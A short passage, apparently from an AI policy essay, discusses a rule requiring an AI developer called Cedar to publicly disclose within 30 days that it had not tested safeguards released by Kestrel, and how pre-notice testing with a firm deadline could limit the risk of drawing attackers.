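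Developers could fairly object that a notice within 30 days would draw attackers to a model whose safeguards might be weak. The regulator could reduce that risk by requiring new tests before the notice appeared. The deadline would have to hold unless those tests found a real weakness, so that a developer could not postpone the notice indefinitely by delaying them. If the new tests went well in Cedar's case, the notice could be short: "Cedar did not test the safeguards that Kestrel released. It has now tested them, and they worked."
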